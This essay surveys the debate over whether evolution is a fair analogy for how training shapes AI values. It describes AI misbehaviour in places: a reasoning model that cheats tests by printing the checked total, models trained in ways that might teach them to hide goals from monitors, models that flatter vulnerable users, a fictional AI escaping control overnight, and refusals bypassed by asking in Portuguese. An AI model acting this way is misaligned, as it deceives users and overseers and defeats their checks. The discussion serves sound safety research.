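Soares and Cannell could agree on all of this. Cannell cares about survival because he is comparing the human case with extinction, while Soares cares about desire because he thinks it predicts what will happen when the options improve, as they did with contraception. Soares imagined an AI inventing "goodness-condoms", ways to get whatever it values without producing anything that people would recognize as good.

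Survival is the natural standard for the question of whether AI will kill everyone, and by that standard humans are one modestly encouraging case. But the couple show that training need not put the trainer's objective into the system. They don't show which human desire an AI's regard for people would resemble. It might be like Lena's love for her children, which has lasted through every change in technology so far, or like her liking for ice cream.

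### A designer who comes back

Byrnes thought it was a mistake to keep asking what evolution would approve of. In 2025 he replaced evolution with a fictional demigod called Ev, who designed human beings 100,000 years ago and wanted them to have high IGF. Ev designs them from scratch. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm so that they can learn about the world during their lives, then adds innate drives, including an aversion to pain and a liking for sugar. She tests groups of humans in Africa and adjusts a few settings until the design works. People end up doing roughly as well for their genes as they can, given how everyone else behaves. None of them has heard of IGF, but this doesn't trouble Ev. She then leaves them alone and comes back in 2025.

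Ev stands for the programmers who will build AGI, and a human lifetime stands for training. The story is the lifetime-learning analogy with 100,000 unsupervised years added at the end. It avoids some objections to using evolution as an analogy, since Ev has intentions and designs the learner directly.

Ev finds people who care intensely about the position of Jupiter, and others covered in tattoos. Some dislike the appetite she gave them and take Ozempic to reduce it. She gave them a taste for novelty so that they would explore their surroundings, but they satisfy it indoors by exploring imaginary worlds. Byrnes noticed that ice cream, social media, puppies and fentanyl all satisfy innate drives more directly than anything in Ev's test environment did. Individuals often resist such things, and Byrnes himself does not want to take cocaine, but he thinks cultures tend to drift towards them as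 their technology improves.

Cannell and Grace would say that Ev, an imagined designer who stands for evolution, should be pleased that humans haven't gone extinct and may even colonize the universe. Byrnes called questions about whether she is satisfied "very stupid", because Ev is made up and the reader can give her any of several final goals that would have led her to design the same ancient humans. For example, she will be horrified when people replace DNA if she cared about DNA in particular, but she may be delighted if any similar molecule would do.

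Byrnes asks instead whether Ev is surprised. The answer depends on what she could have predicted from her design and her tests, both of which the story describes. Developers are in the same position when they decide whether to release a system, because they know only how they built it and how it has behaved so far. Ev would recognize Lena and Tom's love for their children. She would have had more trouble predicting that two well-fed people would control their fertility and stop at two children, even though a few contraceptive methods already existed in her test environment.

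Byrnes claims only that the surprises might be unpleasant, and some could be good. Ev might be pleased to learn about vaccines, for example. The story is therefore a reason to doubt that developers can foresee what a very capable AI will care about, but it doesn't show how often the result would be terrible.

He also imagines that Ev has designed wasps and trees and checked on them after 5,000 generations. When they surprised her, the cause was usually an outside change, such as a shift in climate. Humans surprised her far more, because they changed their own surroundings by inventing things. Byrnes expects that another 100,000 years would shock her even more than the first 100,000 did. He uses this to argue against Pope's view that the human jump was a one-time release of stored-up learning. It is the part of the story that relies on his account of autonomous learning, in which people keep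 generating ideas, judging them and building on the good ones.

One objection is that Ev, the imagined designer who stands for evolution, isn't very intelligent, because anyone who gives a clever species a love of sugar should expect it to make sweeter food. Byrnes hopes that programmers will do better, but he thinks some are already careless about the drives they propose for AI, and he warns that much of what looks obvious now is hindsight. An AI able to invent new technology would have options that none of its designers had considered.

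Another objection is that developers have tools that Ev lacked. Byrnes calls this an important point, but he doubts that testing before release can give high confidence. He notes that he has seen a great deal of human behaviour and can examine his own mind from the inside, yet he remains radically uncertain about what humanity will be like in the future.

He concedes much more about supervision while the system is running. Ev sat on Mount Olympus for 100,000 years while people did as they liked. Developers could watch their AI far more closely, sample its output, inspect its internal workings and design it to accept correction. If they can do this, he writes, that changes the situation completely. Had Ev visited every few years, she might have noticed the first sugar refinery and turned down the reward for sweetness before every street had a confectioner. But she would have had to understand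 what the refinery was for, and people would have had to let her change what they enjoyed, which is the kind of offer Soares expected them to refuse.

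## Whether capabilities or alignment generalize further, and what newer systems show

Watching an AI closely helps only if people can tell good results from bad ones, including results that nobody has produced before. The AI researcher Beren Millidge thinks judging an outcome is easier than producing it. On that basis, his *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities* (2024) argued the reverse of Yudkowsky's 2022 claim that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Byrnes illustrates the argument by noting that he doesn't know how to make a super-plague but is against making one. An AI that picked up this opinion from people would have a value that covers acts far beyond its abilities.

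### Judging an outcome and producing it

Millidge took the idea from an aside in a paper on *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). In this method, people compare a model's answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. The main model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The aside was a conjecture that the reward model usually generalizes better than the main model.

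Computer science gives Millidge some support. Finding two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while with a pencil, but checking that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes a few seconds. According to many theoretical results, checking a proof is far easier than finding one. Millidge thinks this roughly matches the difference between recognizing a good situation and finding a way to reach it.

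He also points out that a reward model is often a small network, or even a single layer, attached to the main model, and that developers never put much effort into training it. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the small part gets its input from inside the large model, which has already done the difficult part of representing what an answer says. Still, it suggests that once a model understands a situation, a simple function of that understanding can predict what people would think of the situation.

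Uncertainty is also easier for a judge to handle. A judge who isn't sure about an outcome can assume it is bad and will generally do fine, whereas an agent trying to change an unpredictable world has to explore it in the right way.

Millidge's evidence from human life is more doubtful. He thinks most human problems come from not knowing what we want or from being unable to get it, and very few from mistaking bad situations for good ones. He notes that young children know what they want long before they can get it. Byrnes gives research on dangerous viruses as a counterexample. He thinks its benefits are far too small to justify the risk of catastrophic leaks. Governments could stop this research, but they often fund it. An AI that talked officials out of it would need better judgement than theirs, which it couldn't get by learning their preferences.

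Millidge thinks values are also easy to learn, because people love discussing them and language models are trained on those discussions. He concludes that AI systems are increasingly unlikely to fail to *understand* human values. Soares could agree with that. The AI in his 2022 scenario answered moral questions perfectly well, but its answers didn't govern what it did. Millidge admits that he doesn't completely understand how to instil values in an agent, and that a powerful model trained directly against a weaker reward model may find answers that the reward model wrongly rates as good. He says that such a gap in power is typical of current systems.

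People who argue about whether capabilities or alignment "generalizes further" often mean different things. One claim is that skills work in a wider range of situations than traits such as honesty do. Another is that training on human feedback produces real skills but only an imitation of good values. Millidge's argument is mostly about a model's ability to recognize what people value, so it doesn't refute either claim. *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* makes a case closer to the second. It grants that training favours simple solutions, which helps a model that acts smart in training keep acting smart elsewhere, but denies that this preference helps good behaviour as much. On this account, the main obstacle is not that the AI is confused about what its supervisors want.

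### Generation, selection and accumulation

In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes asks what lets a mind go beyond what anyone taught it. A group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, despite receiving no new data. DeepMind's AlphaZero also improves without new data, by playing chess against itself, because it has a built-in simulator that determines who has won. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a formal proof, provides similar feedback in mathematics. By January 2025 developers were already training systems to search for proofs that Lean would accept.

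Human mathematicians built their subject without Lean, a program that checks proofs. Byrnes attributes this to *discernment*, a sense of whether an idea is plausible and fits with everything else. Discernment can improve with practice even if nobody supplies the right answers. He cites Alexander Grothendieck, who felt like a "dumb ox" beside quicker colleagues but rebuilt the foundations of a large part of modern mathematics. Discernment matters for AI because no program can check a proposal in military strategy, law or moral philosophy the way Lean checks a proof.

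Byrnes says open-ended progress requires generating and passing on ideas, selecting the good ones, and building new ideas on them. He thinks Pope's account of human culture covers only the first of these. Language models already take in human knowledge in bulk, but Byrnes argues that a system that generates ideas without selecting and building on them will fill up with nonsense unless people keep sorting its output.

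A little arithmetic shows why selection matters so much. Let $g$ be the share of new ideas that are good, $a$ the chance that the selector keeps a good idea, and $b$ the chance that it keeps a bad one. The share of good ideas among those it keeps is

$$s = \frac{ga}{ga + (1-g)b}$$

Suppose 1 idea in 10 is good and the selector keeps 9 good ideas out of 10. If it also keeps 1 bad idea in 10, half of the ideas it keeps are bad, and if a new idea depends on five of them, the chance that all five are good is only 3 per cent. If it keeps 1 bad idea in 100, 91 per cent of the ideas it keeps are good, and the chance rises to 62 per cent. Generating ten times as many ideas doesn't change these percentages.

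The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a modest improvement in judgement could have a large effect. A commenter on Pope's essay had suggested something like this, a threshold at which AIs can build one insight on another reliably enough that the results stop deteriorating. Another reader doubted that understanding how science works would produce a jump, since plenty of moderately intelligent people already understand it. That reader also thought developers would use earlier AIs to filter the training data for later ones, which would make the gain more gradual.

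Selection can rely on new evidence from the world, on discernment, or on both. Natural selection uses only evidence, and pen-and-paper mathematics uses only discernment. Byrnes calls evidence the fuel of research and discernment its "engine and steering wheel", because someone has to decide which experiment is worth doing and what its result means. He uses this distinction to argue against Pope's suggestion that an AI might advance rapidly by gathering new data very quickly. If gathering data were the only way to advance, people could track an AI's progress by counting its experiments. But some scientists learn much more than others from the same amount of measurement, and Byrnes says that in his own neuroscience research, the data he needs often already exist in papers that nobody has analysed well.

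Byrnes imagines a cynic who says that people have no such discernment, since the subjects without clear right answers are the very ones that have made no progress in fifty years. A reader offered religion as a stronger example, because the best predictor of a person's religion is the one they were born into. Byrnes concedes "a kernel of truth" but thinks the cynic goes too far. If the cynic is even half right, an AI may have trouble making rapid progress in philosophy. People would also be poor judges of what it told them about the subject, and Millidge's argument requires them to be good judges.

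Byrnes accepted that the chatbots of early 2025 had some discernment. OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason in writing before it answers, would often stop and question its own last step. But a model could keep such a correction only within one conversation, unless its developers trained it again. A person who notices that a belief makes no sense can drop it for good, and a scientific community can remove wrong ideas from its textbooks. Byrnes therefore judged that no publicly available model had all three ingredients to any significant degree.

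An AI that did have them would also test its own values, because each round of discovery would give it new options and new ways of thinking, and so create more of the distribution shifts that people worry about. Yudkowsky argued that reality "hits back" at false beliefs, but Byrnes sees no comparable source of correction for values. For example, learning how to make a contraceptive pill didn't tell people whether it was good to want to take one.

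In the comments, a reader argued that progress would be gradual enough to give developers practice, citing the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that the computing power needed for pre-training rises as the 20th power of the accuracy wanted. Doubling the accuracy would then take $2^{20}$, or about a million, times as much computing power. Byrnes answered that he wasn't talking about larger models. He said people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with essentially the same brains they had 100,000 years ago and no upgrades from outside humanity, whereas language models have improved because people kept giving them more layers and better training. Even an AI that designs its successors, he said, would be doing something different from what humanity did, more like early humans breeding cleverer children.

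### How closely people supervise

Byrnes reconciles the two sides by asking how much of this process the AI runs by itself. If people take part in almost every step, they can give feedback on each new option as it comes up, and Millidge's argument works well. If the AI repeats the process many times alone, its motives have to survive changes that nobody foresaw or gave feedback on.

He is happy with how people use today's language models, which he compares to word processors, but he doesn't think we can infer much from this about later systems. He doesn't object when researchers hope that AI will speed up alignment research by 50 per cent. Others hope that AI will speed it up tenfold or replace the researchers. He thinks this would require an AI that can generate, select and accumulate ideas by itself, which is the kind of AI that the research is supposed to make safe.

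Supervision may also weaken while people are still nominally in charge. One commenter suggested that people could ask an advanced AI what would happen under a given plan and then rely on their own taste. Byrnes pointed out that an AI which understands the subject far better than they do has to decide what to mention and which comparisons to draw, and that those decisions depend on values. He said that nobody is in control if only the AI has the understanding and only the people have the good taste.

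Optimists can also accept that an AI will work alone but argue that its motives will last. It might apply its inventiveness only to its job, such as designing a protein. Byrnes worries that it could also apply it to its own wants, as people who once climbed hills for the view now play the video game *Zelda* indoors instead. Soares has argued that an AI skilled at improving its own thinking will come to rethink its goals. Byrnes isn't sure that it must, and considers this step neither safe by default nor doomed.

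The best optimistic argument in the comments was that training gives an AI detailed information about what people want, whereas Ev gave her humans only a few crude drives. Language models are trained on millions of personal stories, court judgements and books of philosophy, and developers can also train them on an explicit description of how they should behave. Another commenter added that goals expressed in concepts should carry over to new situations better than goals based on simple sensory signals such as sweetness. These are real differences from the human case. Byrnes replied that the shift he fears hasn't happened yet, so the good behaviour of today's models can't settle the matter. He may be right, but his reply also means that very little evidence could count against his view until an AI of the relevant kind exists.

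Another reader put the disagreement in terms of *slack*, meaning how far an optimizing process runs between corrections. Some reinforcement learning methods update their estimates after every move, others only after the game ends, and natural selection made its corrections only over whole lifetimes. Byrnes replied that he didn't follow all of this, but he agreed that the problem would disappear if AIs always had much the same concepts and powers as their supervisors and people kept realigning them. He called that assumption dubious. *A lens on the sharp left turn* (2025) later used the idea of slack to connect Pope's argument with Byrnes's.

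Byrnes ends up mostly pessimistic, but he mentions one way to avoid having to predict the outcome. People generally leave the future to the next generation without knowing what it will choose to do. Similarly, if developers could give AIs social and moral drives that people were happy with, they might decide to trust whatever those AIs came to want. He doesn't think current training produces such drives by default.

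### Training on long written reasoning

The models that came after o1 raised a new question about the evolution analogy. Developers give a model a problem whose answer a program can check, and the model writes out its reasoning, sometimes at great length, before it answers. If the answer is right, training makes everything the model wrote on the way to it more likely. In the simplest version of the method, the parameters $\theta$ move in the direction

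$$\mathbb{E}\Big[R \sum_t \nabla \log \pi_\theta(z_t \mid x, z_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $x$ is the problem, $z_t$ is the $t$-th token (a word or piece of a word) the model writes, $\pi_\theta$ gives the probability of that token given everything before it, and $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. They hope that good reasoning on checkable problems will carry over to other problems. In early 2025 Byrnes thought this had partly worked in science and mathematics, though he had heard that such models got slightly worse at poetry.

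The method has two levels. During one attempt, the model tries an idea, finds a mistake and changes its approach while its weights stay fixed. The training algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly and discards the text the model wrote. This resembles how animals learn within their lifetimes while evolution acts across generations, and a reader of Pope's 2023 essay asked whether the resemblance should move people back toward the evolution analogy.

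Another reader replied that training, unlike selection, can act on the reasoning itself. The formula has a term for every token of the reasoning, even though the reward depends only on the answer. Developers could go further and have the reward function score the reasoning too. The reader also pointed out that a model starts each attempt with what it learned in pre-training, including its concepts of human values.

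The gap between the amounts of work at the two levels is also smaller than in Pope's account. If a training step uses 1,000 attempts of 10,000 tokens each, the model writes 10 million tokens for each change to its weights, compared with Pope's estimate of about 1.2 billion brain updates per generation. Counting each token as a step of learning is generous, since the weights don't change as the model writes. So reasoning training has two levels, as evolution does, but it doesn't obviously have the large amount of discarded learning that Pope thinks caused the human jump. The comparison could become closer if attempts grew much longer.

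Rewarding or penalizing a model's written reasoning during training has a drawback. For example, a model asked to fix a program might write that the tests check only one total, so it could just print that number. It then does so and passes. A reward based only on the result would reinforce both the thought and the cheating. A reward function that also scores the reasoning could penalize the thought, but the model might then learn to cheat without writing it down, and people would lose the warning. Developers may therefore prefer not to score the reasoning.

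AI developers have sometimes trained on a model's written reasoning by accident. Redwood Research, an AI-safety organization, listed several cases in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* ("CoT" means chain of thought, the written reasoning). In the largest, Anthropic reported that a technical error had exposed about 8 per cent of the reasoning in Claude Mythos's training to the reward function. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two other models. OpenAI investigated a similar mistake of its own, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* found most of its evidence reassuring. The reviewer still put the chance that the training had taught the models to leave worrying goals out of their reasoning at perhaps 3 per cent.

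These accidents confirm that training can act on a model's reasoning in a way that selection could never act on an animal's thoughts, and that developers don't always know when this is happening. The difference from evolution may also shrink. The reader who made the reply expected developers to move models away from reasoning in ordinary language, because it isn't the best medium for every problem. Whatever replaced it would be hard to read or grade.

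### Mathematics and AI research in 2026

When Byrnes wrote in January 2025, no AI had proved a long-standing mathematical conjecture by itself. OpenAI's 2026 results have very probably made that premise outdated. In August the company published solutions to ten problems, each at least ten years old. Quartz (2026) reported that the Lean versions of all ten proofs had no gaps. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI said that its model had generated the mathematical arguments, while people helped to write them up and translate them into Lean.

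A much larger release followed on 6 October, when OpenAI announced in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that an unreleased model had produced 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, OpenAI claims to have fully solved 63 per cent of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27 per cent. The model had tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced a publishable result on roughly 9 per cent of them. Each result took, on average, computing power equal to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

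Leech and colleagues report that 42 per cent of the 372 results have a complete Lean proof. The share is lower when counted by manuscript, because many families contain several. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026) reported that Lean had verified 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22 per cent. Most of the rest need expert readers. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal in advanced mathematics.

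Even a Lean proof needs some human checking. Lean confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in. If that statement differs slightly from the original problem, the proof is valid but solves a different problem. Leech and colleagues noted on 10 October that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. Lean also can't determine whether a theorem is new or worth having.

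For Byrnes's three ingredients, the evidence is uneven:

| Ingredient | What the October release shows |
|---|---|
| Generation | Proposed solutions to hundreds of open problems in many areas of mathematics |
| Selection | Lean for some results, and an unclear mixture of the model's judgement and people's for the others |
| Accumulation | Some families draw further consequences from a result, but people posed the problems |

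The results without Lean proofs matter most to Byrnes's argument, because in January 2025 he thought AI couldn't do open-ended mathematics without a proof assistant. If experts confirm most of them, that will suggest the model has a good deal of mathematical discernment. It won't show how the model acquired that discernment, since training on Lean proofs could have helped with problems that nobody had formalized. OpenAI released prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results, so outsiders also can't tell how often it was confident in a wrong proof.

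There is even less evidence about accumulation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* says that most results came from one fixed procedure, with exceptions that include work on the Riemann zeta function. Solving 372 problems chosen by people is impressive, but in Byrnes's locked building, the mathematicians spend a month choosing their own questions and using each week's theorems in the next week's work. A closer test of his claim would be to let one system work for months and check whether its later results depended on its earlier ones.

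The release complicates Millidge's argument in a way he may not have expected. Checking a proof may be easier than finding one, but his argument is more useful if judges can also check work as fast as AIs produce it. An AI can now produce a proof in hours, but experts may need months or years to accept it, as International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes of major results in general. OpenAI had already observed in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of specialized proofs is hard to establish without expert review. Lean helps enormously with checking proofs, but people who supervise an AI's business plans or its alignment research have no comparable tool.

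AI-led research bears more directly on the speed of progress. In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on tests of the model, the company said it had found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress.

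If the index is roughly right, AI contributes a large and quickly growing share of the work on better AI, which is one of the two routes to rapid progress that Pope described in 2023, but the overall pace has not yet jumped. That fits his forecast of a less abrupt change than the human one, though he expected the sharp acceleration only once AI contributed more than people did, and its share is well below that at 26 per cent. This is little evidence about Byrnes's kind of autonomous learning, because each improvement still reaches the AI through a new round of training that people oversee.

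The mathematics makes it harder to argue that AI can't go beyond what people already know, but none of this evidence tests the claim about values. Lean rejects a false lemma regardless of the motives of the system that wrote it, and many different motives could lead a model to run a research project well. Learning whether good motives last as an AI goes beyond human knowledge would require tracking what it wants through many rounds of its own discoveries.

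## The analogy in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" and its reviewers

Until 2025, most people who argued about the evolution analogy did so on a few forums. That September, Yudkowsky and Soares took it to the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI with anything like current methods, everyone on Earth will die. Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the book reached number 8 in Apple Books' nonfiction chart and number 2 in the UK. The fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For", presents the analogy, and the book's website adds long supplementary pages.

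### Sucralose and squirrels

The chapter begins with a parable in which Klurl and Trapaucius watch apes on the savannah and try to predict what will become of them. The chapter's main example is the sweet tooth, which Yudkowsky also used in his 2007 post. It keeps ice cream and adds sucralose, which tastes sweet but provides almost no energy.

*Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes the passage that applies this to AI. In it, developers train a helpful assistant with gradient descent, which responds only to the assistant's behaviour and its consequences. The training happens to build mechanisms that push the AI towards, say, getting cheerful replies from users. A more capable AI with those mechanisms wouldn't care about cheerfulness itself. Once it could invent new options, it would find interactions it liked better than any it had met in training. The cheerful user corresponds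 to a ripe berry, and whatever the AI invents later corresponds to sucralose.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, a page on the book's website, adds the example of a squirrel. Squirrels hide nuts because they feel an urge to, probably without knowing that winter is coming. A squirrel that wanted to pass on its genes could work out that it should store food, but it would need concepts of winter, eating and mating. Its ancestors had to survive many winters before a brain capable of this could evolve. Selection therefore favoured the urge, which works rather badly. A few studies suggest that squirrels leave more than 70 per cent of their hidden nuts unrecovered.

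Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also selects whatever most easily improves behaviour. Developers often rewarded language models for flattering users, and some models kept flattering people at risk of psychosis. An AI that wanted its users to do well would presumably have stopped, so Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that these models have something like an urge to flatter.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the developers of modern AI to natural selection rather than to an engineer, because developers select for good output without knowing what produces it. Yudkowsky and Soares don't insist that AI will repeat the squirrel's history, but they expect any method of growing a superintelligence to run into complications, even one with no parallel in biology.

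In *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, wrote that evolution illustrates that the link between a training target and what a much smarter mind ends up pursuing is "complex and contingent by default". He denied that the analogy was an argument of the form "evolution didn't align us, therefore humans won't align AI". His claim is about values and doesn't require the sudden jump in ability that Soares defended in 2022.

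Reviewers still disagreed about whether the book's argument needs a sudden jump in AI ability. In its disaster story, engineers leave an AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight, and it finds a way to escape their control. Clara Collier, a critic of the book, thought this made sense only if Sable differed radically from earlier systems. She expected a wide range of ability levels at which AIs outdo human experts but can't take over the world, and she thought a lot would depend on how people responded during that period. In his reply to MacAskill, Bensinger argued that gradual progress wouldn't remove the danger, using the example of a general who receives one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but tests done before the general can stage a coup don't reliably show what he will do once he can. Neither argument relies on human prehistory, which had been Soares's main evidence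 for a fast change.

### How the supplement answers the main objection

Critics had said since 2021 that gradient descent differs from natural selection. In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and argue that the differences make a good outcome less likely.

Their example is friendship. Our ancestors did better if others thought they were good friends. Selection had only a small number of genes to work with, and making people real friends was a simple way to make them seem like good ones. Encoding a complete guide to lying would have taken far more genes. People also had to seem honest before they were clever enough to tell when a lie was safe. Gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly and can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it depends much less on the simple solution. A model can learn to talk like a friend without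 becoming one, just as someone can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019) had used the same bottleneck to argue that a mismatch was unusually *likely* in the human case. The two arguments are compatible because they concern different goals. The genome had little room for either a concept of genetic fitness or an elaborate pretence of friendship. A large network has room for both the goal its developers intend and a convincing imitation of that goal, so we can't tell from the network's size which one training will find.

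Yudkowsky and Soares have another reason to expect an AI to learn the wrong goal. The training data fit "do what is really helpful" and "get people to say you are helpful" equally well. This reason does not depend on the analogy with evolution.

The comparison also led Yudkowsky and Soares to the "wild guess" that language models from around 2024 made up for a lack of depth with a vast stock of memorized patterns. Selection can try entirely different ways of building an organism, whereas gradient descent adjusts the numbers in a fixed structure. Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, has 126 layers that each perform about four operations in sequence, so it takes about 500 consecutive steps to produce a token, though it can take more by writing out its reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares noted in August 2025 that newer models already seemed less shallow, and warned against loose comparisons such as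 placing AI at the lizard stage.

Yudkowsky and Soares come closest to the lifetime-learning analogy in *Human Values Are Contingent*, where they reject the idea that people could "raise the AI like a child". They suggest that early humans predicted one another by using their own brains as models. This modeling isn't fully separate from a person's own feelings, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. An AI has no toes and no sense of pain, so it has to learn about people from the outside. Culture also shaped human kindness, but it did so through human brains. They think the abolition of slavery owed a good deal to the Christian belief that God made everyone, and they aren't sure that humanity would have ended slavery without it.

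The argument in *Human Values Are Contingent* is a good reply to anyone who expects an AI to become kind merely by reading text written by kind people. Byrnes had reached a similar view using the lifetime-learning analogy, because he traced much of human decency to an innate reward that AIs might lack. But *Human Values Are Contingent* doesn't answer Pope's argument that rewards shape what a learner comes to value and that developers choose the rewards, which never depended on giving an AI a human childhood. It also doesn't discuss his claim that ancestral and modern humans were separate training runs.

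Yudkowsky and Soares answered one of the old rebuttals with a new argument about the genome, but mostly restated their case on lifetime learning. In *JDP Reviews IABIED*, jdp (2025) complained that the book never mentions or responds to specific critics.

### Words the book no longer uses

jdp, who had followed Yudkowsky's work for years, disliked much of the book but considered it a substantial improvement on his earlier writing. The words "paperclip" and "mesaoptimizer" don't appear in it. Instead, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize how hard it is to predict what an AI will prefer after training has changed it many times.

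In the comments, jdp said that earlier forum posts had described "daemons in the weights", hidden agents inside a network that work against its training. jdp thought this idea came from seeing gradient descent as more like evolution than it is, which is a version of the objection that Byrnes and Pope had raised. jdp also complained that the idea had convinced researchers that they were stuck on impossible problems, and that some had turned to other work.

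Jeremy Gillen replied that the AI in the book is still a deceptive mesa-optimizer, because it plans, was produced by gradient descent, and hides its nature from its makers. He thought many people had attached the term to older, wilder ideas that the 2019 paper had replaced with something more reasonable. The paper supports him, since it applies the term to the whole trained network. But jdp was describing how people had used the term, and Gillen agreed that some of the earlier speculation was confused.

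jdp's own worry about AI owes nothing to evolution. Language models now represent human judgement quite well, which jdp thinks basically solves a problem Nick Bostrom described in 2014, how to get human values into a machine before it becomes too powerful to correct. But a judge with merely human abilities can't tell whether a superintelligent planner's proposal is good or only looks good. The judge would have to become superintelligent too, and its values might drift on the way, with nothing to correct them as the world corrects mistakes about physics. Yudkowsky made nearly the same contrast in 2022, so someone can reject his comparison with evolution and still share his main concern.

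Nina Panickssery was harsher, writing that evolutionary metaphors "don't constitute an argument" and taking their presence as a sign that Yudkowsky's views hadn't changed. Garrett Baker answered that Yudkowsky had changed what he used evolution for. One of Yudkowsky's old posts asks why elephants starve when their last teeth fall out, though a painless death wouldn't reduce their fitness. There, evolution stands for a powerful AI that doesn't care about anyone, while in the book it stands for the training process, and the concern is that the resulting AIs want something other than what they were trained for.

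Panickssery accepted the correction. Baker is right that the argument changed, although Yudkowsky's 2007 post on cookies already contained the biological half of the newer version. The correction doesn't affect Panickssery's first point, because anyone using the changed metaphor must still give a reason to think that training will turn out the same way.

*The Selfish Machine?*, a paper by the philosophers Boudry and Friederich in *Philosophical Studies*, examines another argument from evolution. Dan Hendrycks claims that AI systems will themselves undergo natural selection, which will give them drives for self-preservation, dominance and resources. This claim doesn't require gradient descent to resemble evolution, so Pope's objections to the analogy don't apply to it, and refuting it wouldn't undermine the book's argument.

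### MacAskill and the version without evolution

The philosopher William MacAskill reviewed the book on X. According to Bensinger, MacAskill objected that machine-learning engineers have many tools that evolution lacked, and that current AIs are imperfectly aligned but not catastrophically misaligned. A commenter addressing MacAskill said one of his core arguments was that models can be tested in a wide variety of environments. Christiano had said much of this in 2022, when he compared developers to breeders who can choose conditions and inspect the results.

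Bensinger agreed that the tools exist, and pointed out that the book itself discusses the differences between evolution and AI development. He doubted that the tools would be enough in a race to superintelligence. Then he restated the argument without evolution:

1. Selecting a mind for successful behaviour tends to give it many internal drives, which balance one another under training conditions.
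2. Current AI models show signs of such drives, including strange ones, even when companies try hard to make them behave normally.
3. Developers suppress the symptoms without understanding the causes, so the drives remain and appear again elsewhere.

To illustrate the last step, he mentioned models that misbehave when users switch to Portuguese. In the book's account of this case, companies trained models in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but in 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese.

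That is better evidence about AI than any example involving squirrels, but it supports only a fairly modest conclusion, that the refusals covered fewer cases than the developers had hoped. The developers could train on Portuguese as well, and the failure doesn't show that the model had a motive of its own. Bensinger would answer that developers will always miss something, and that the remaining gaps will matter more when an AI is powerful. This makes a disaster possible, and perhaps likely, but the book claims that it is practically certain.

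MacAskill made a similar complaint in his reply. He said Bensinger had badly misunderstood his views on policy, and that he himself favoured many measures to reduce the risk, including ways to slow a sudden acceleration in AI progress. He had elsewhere put the risk at between 1 and 10 per cent. If the book claims that present alignment work will be insufficient, he asked, how can anyone be so confident when future researchers may have more time and the help of advanced AIs? He didn't return to evolution. Collier wrote that she would have accepted a book claiming an unacceptably high chance that everyone might die.

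### Ice cream, dogs and monkeys

Other reviewers examined the book's examples. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* called the step from evolution to AI barely justified and asked for cases in which such misalignment had already occurred. It also argued that human tastes have stayed quite normal, since people like ice cream and don't drink jet fuel. A commenter replied that this was backwards and that we call ice cream normal only because people like it. The reviewer accepted this and argued instead that someone who knew our ancestors liked berries would find ice cream a little odd, but would find it far stranger if people spent their whole lives eating as much sugar as they could without dying.

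The revised objection resembles Sotala's from 2023, that human history shows some drift from what selection favoured but doesn't show that drift makes the original goal unrecognizable. This is reasonable about sugar, but contraception is a bigger departure, and a defender of the analogy would choose that example.

*If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* raises an objection that seems to be new. Selection favoured reproduction, and calories were only a means to it. In a rich country, too much sugar makes people obese, which harms their health and fertility, so switching to sucralose brings them closer to what selection favoured. People also don't want unlimited amounts of sucralose, and they don't forgo having children to eat it or kill animals such as dolphins to make more.

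This makes sucralose a poor example of people defeating evolution's purpose, but it does less damage to the claim that such inventions are hard to foresee. People drink diet cola because they want sweetness without getting fat, and if food became scarce, the same drink would not help them survive. The remark about dolphins raises the separate question of whether an AI's wants would also be easy to satisfy. The taste for sweetness can't answer this, because appetite is only one kind of motive.

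*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, written when Claude 4.5 Opus was a current model, offers a more developed alternative. It points out that breeders selected dogs for their behaviour in homes and on farms, and that dogs now have a strong hormonal response to human faces and lower levels of stress hormones than wolves. Judging dogs by how well they spread their genes in every possible environment would miss what the breeding was for. The analogy isn't completely reassuring, however, because a superintelligence with a dog's psychology might replace people with owners who always had time to play.

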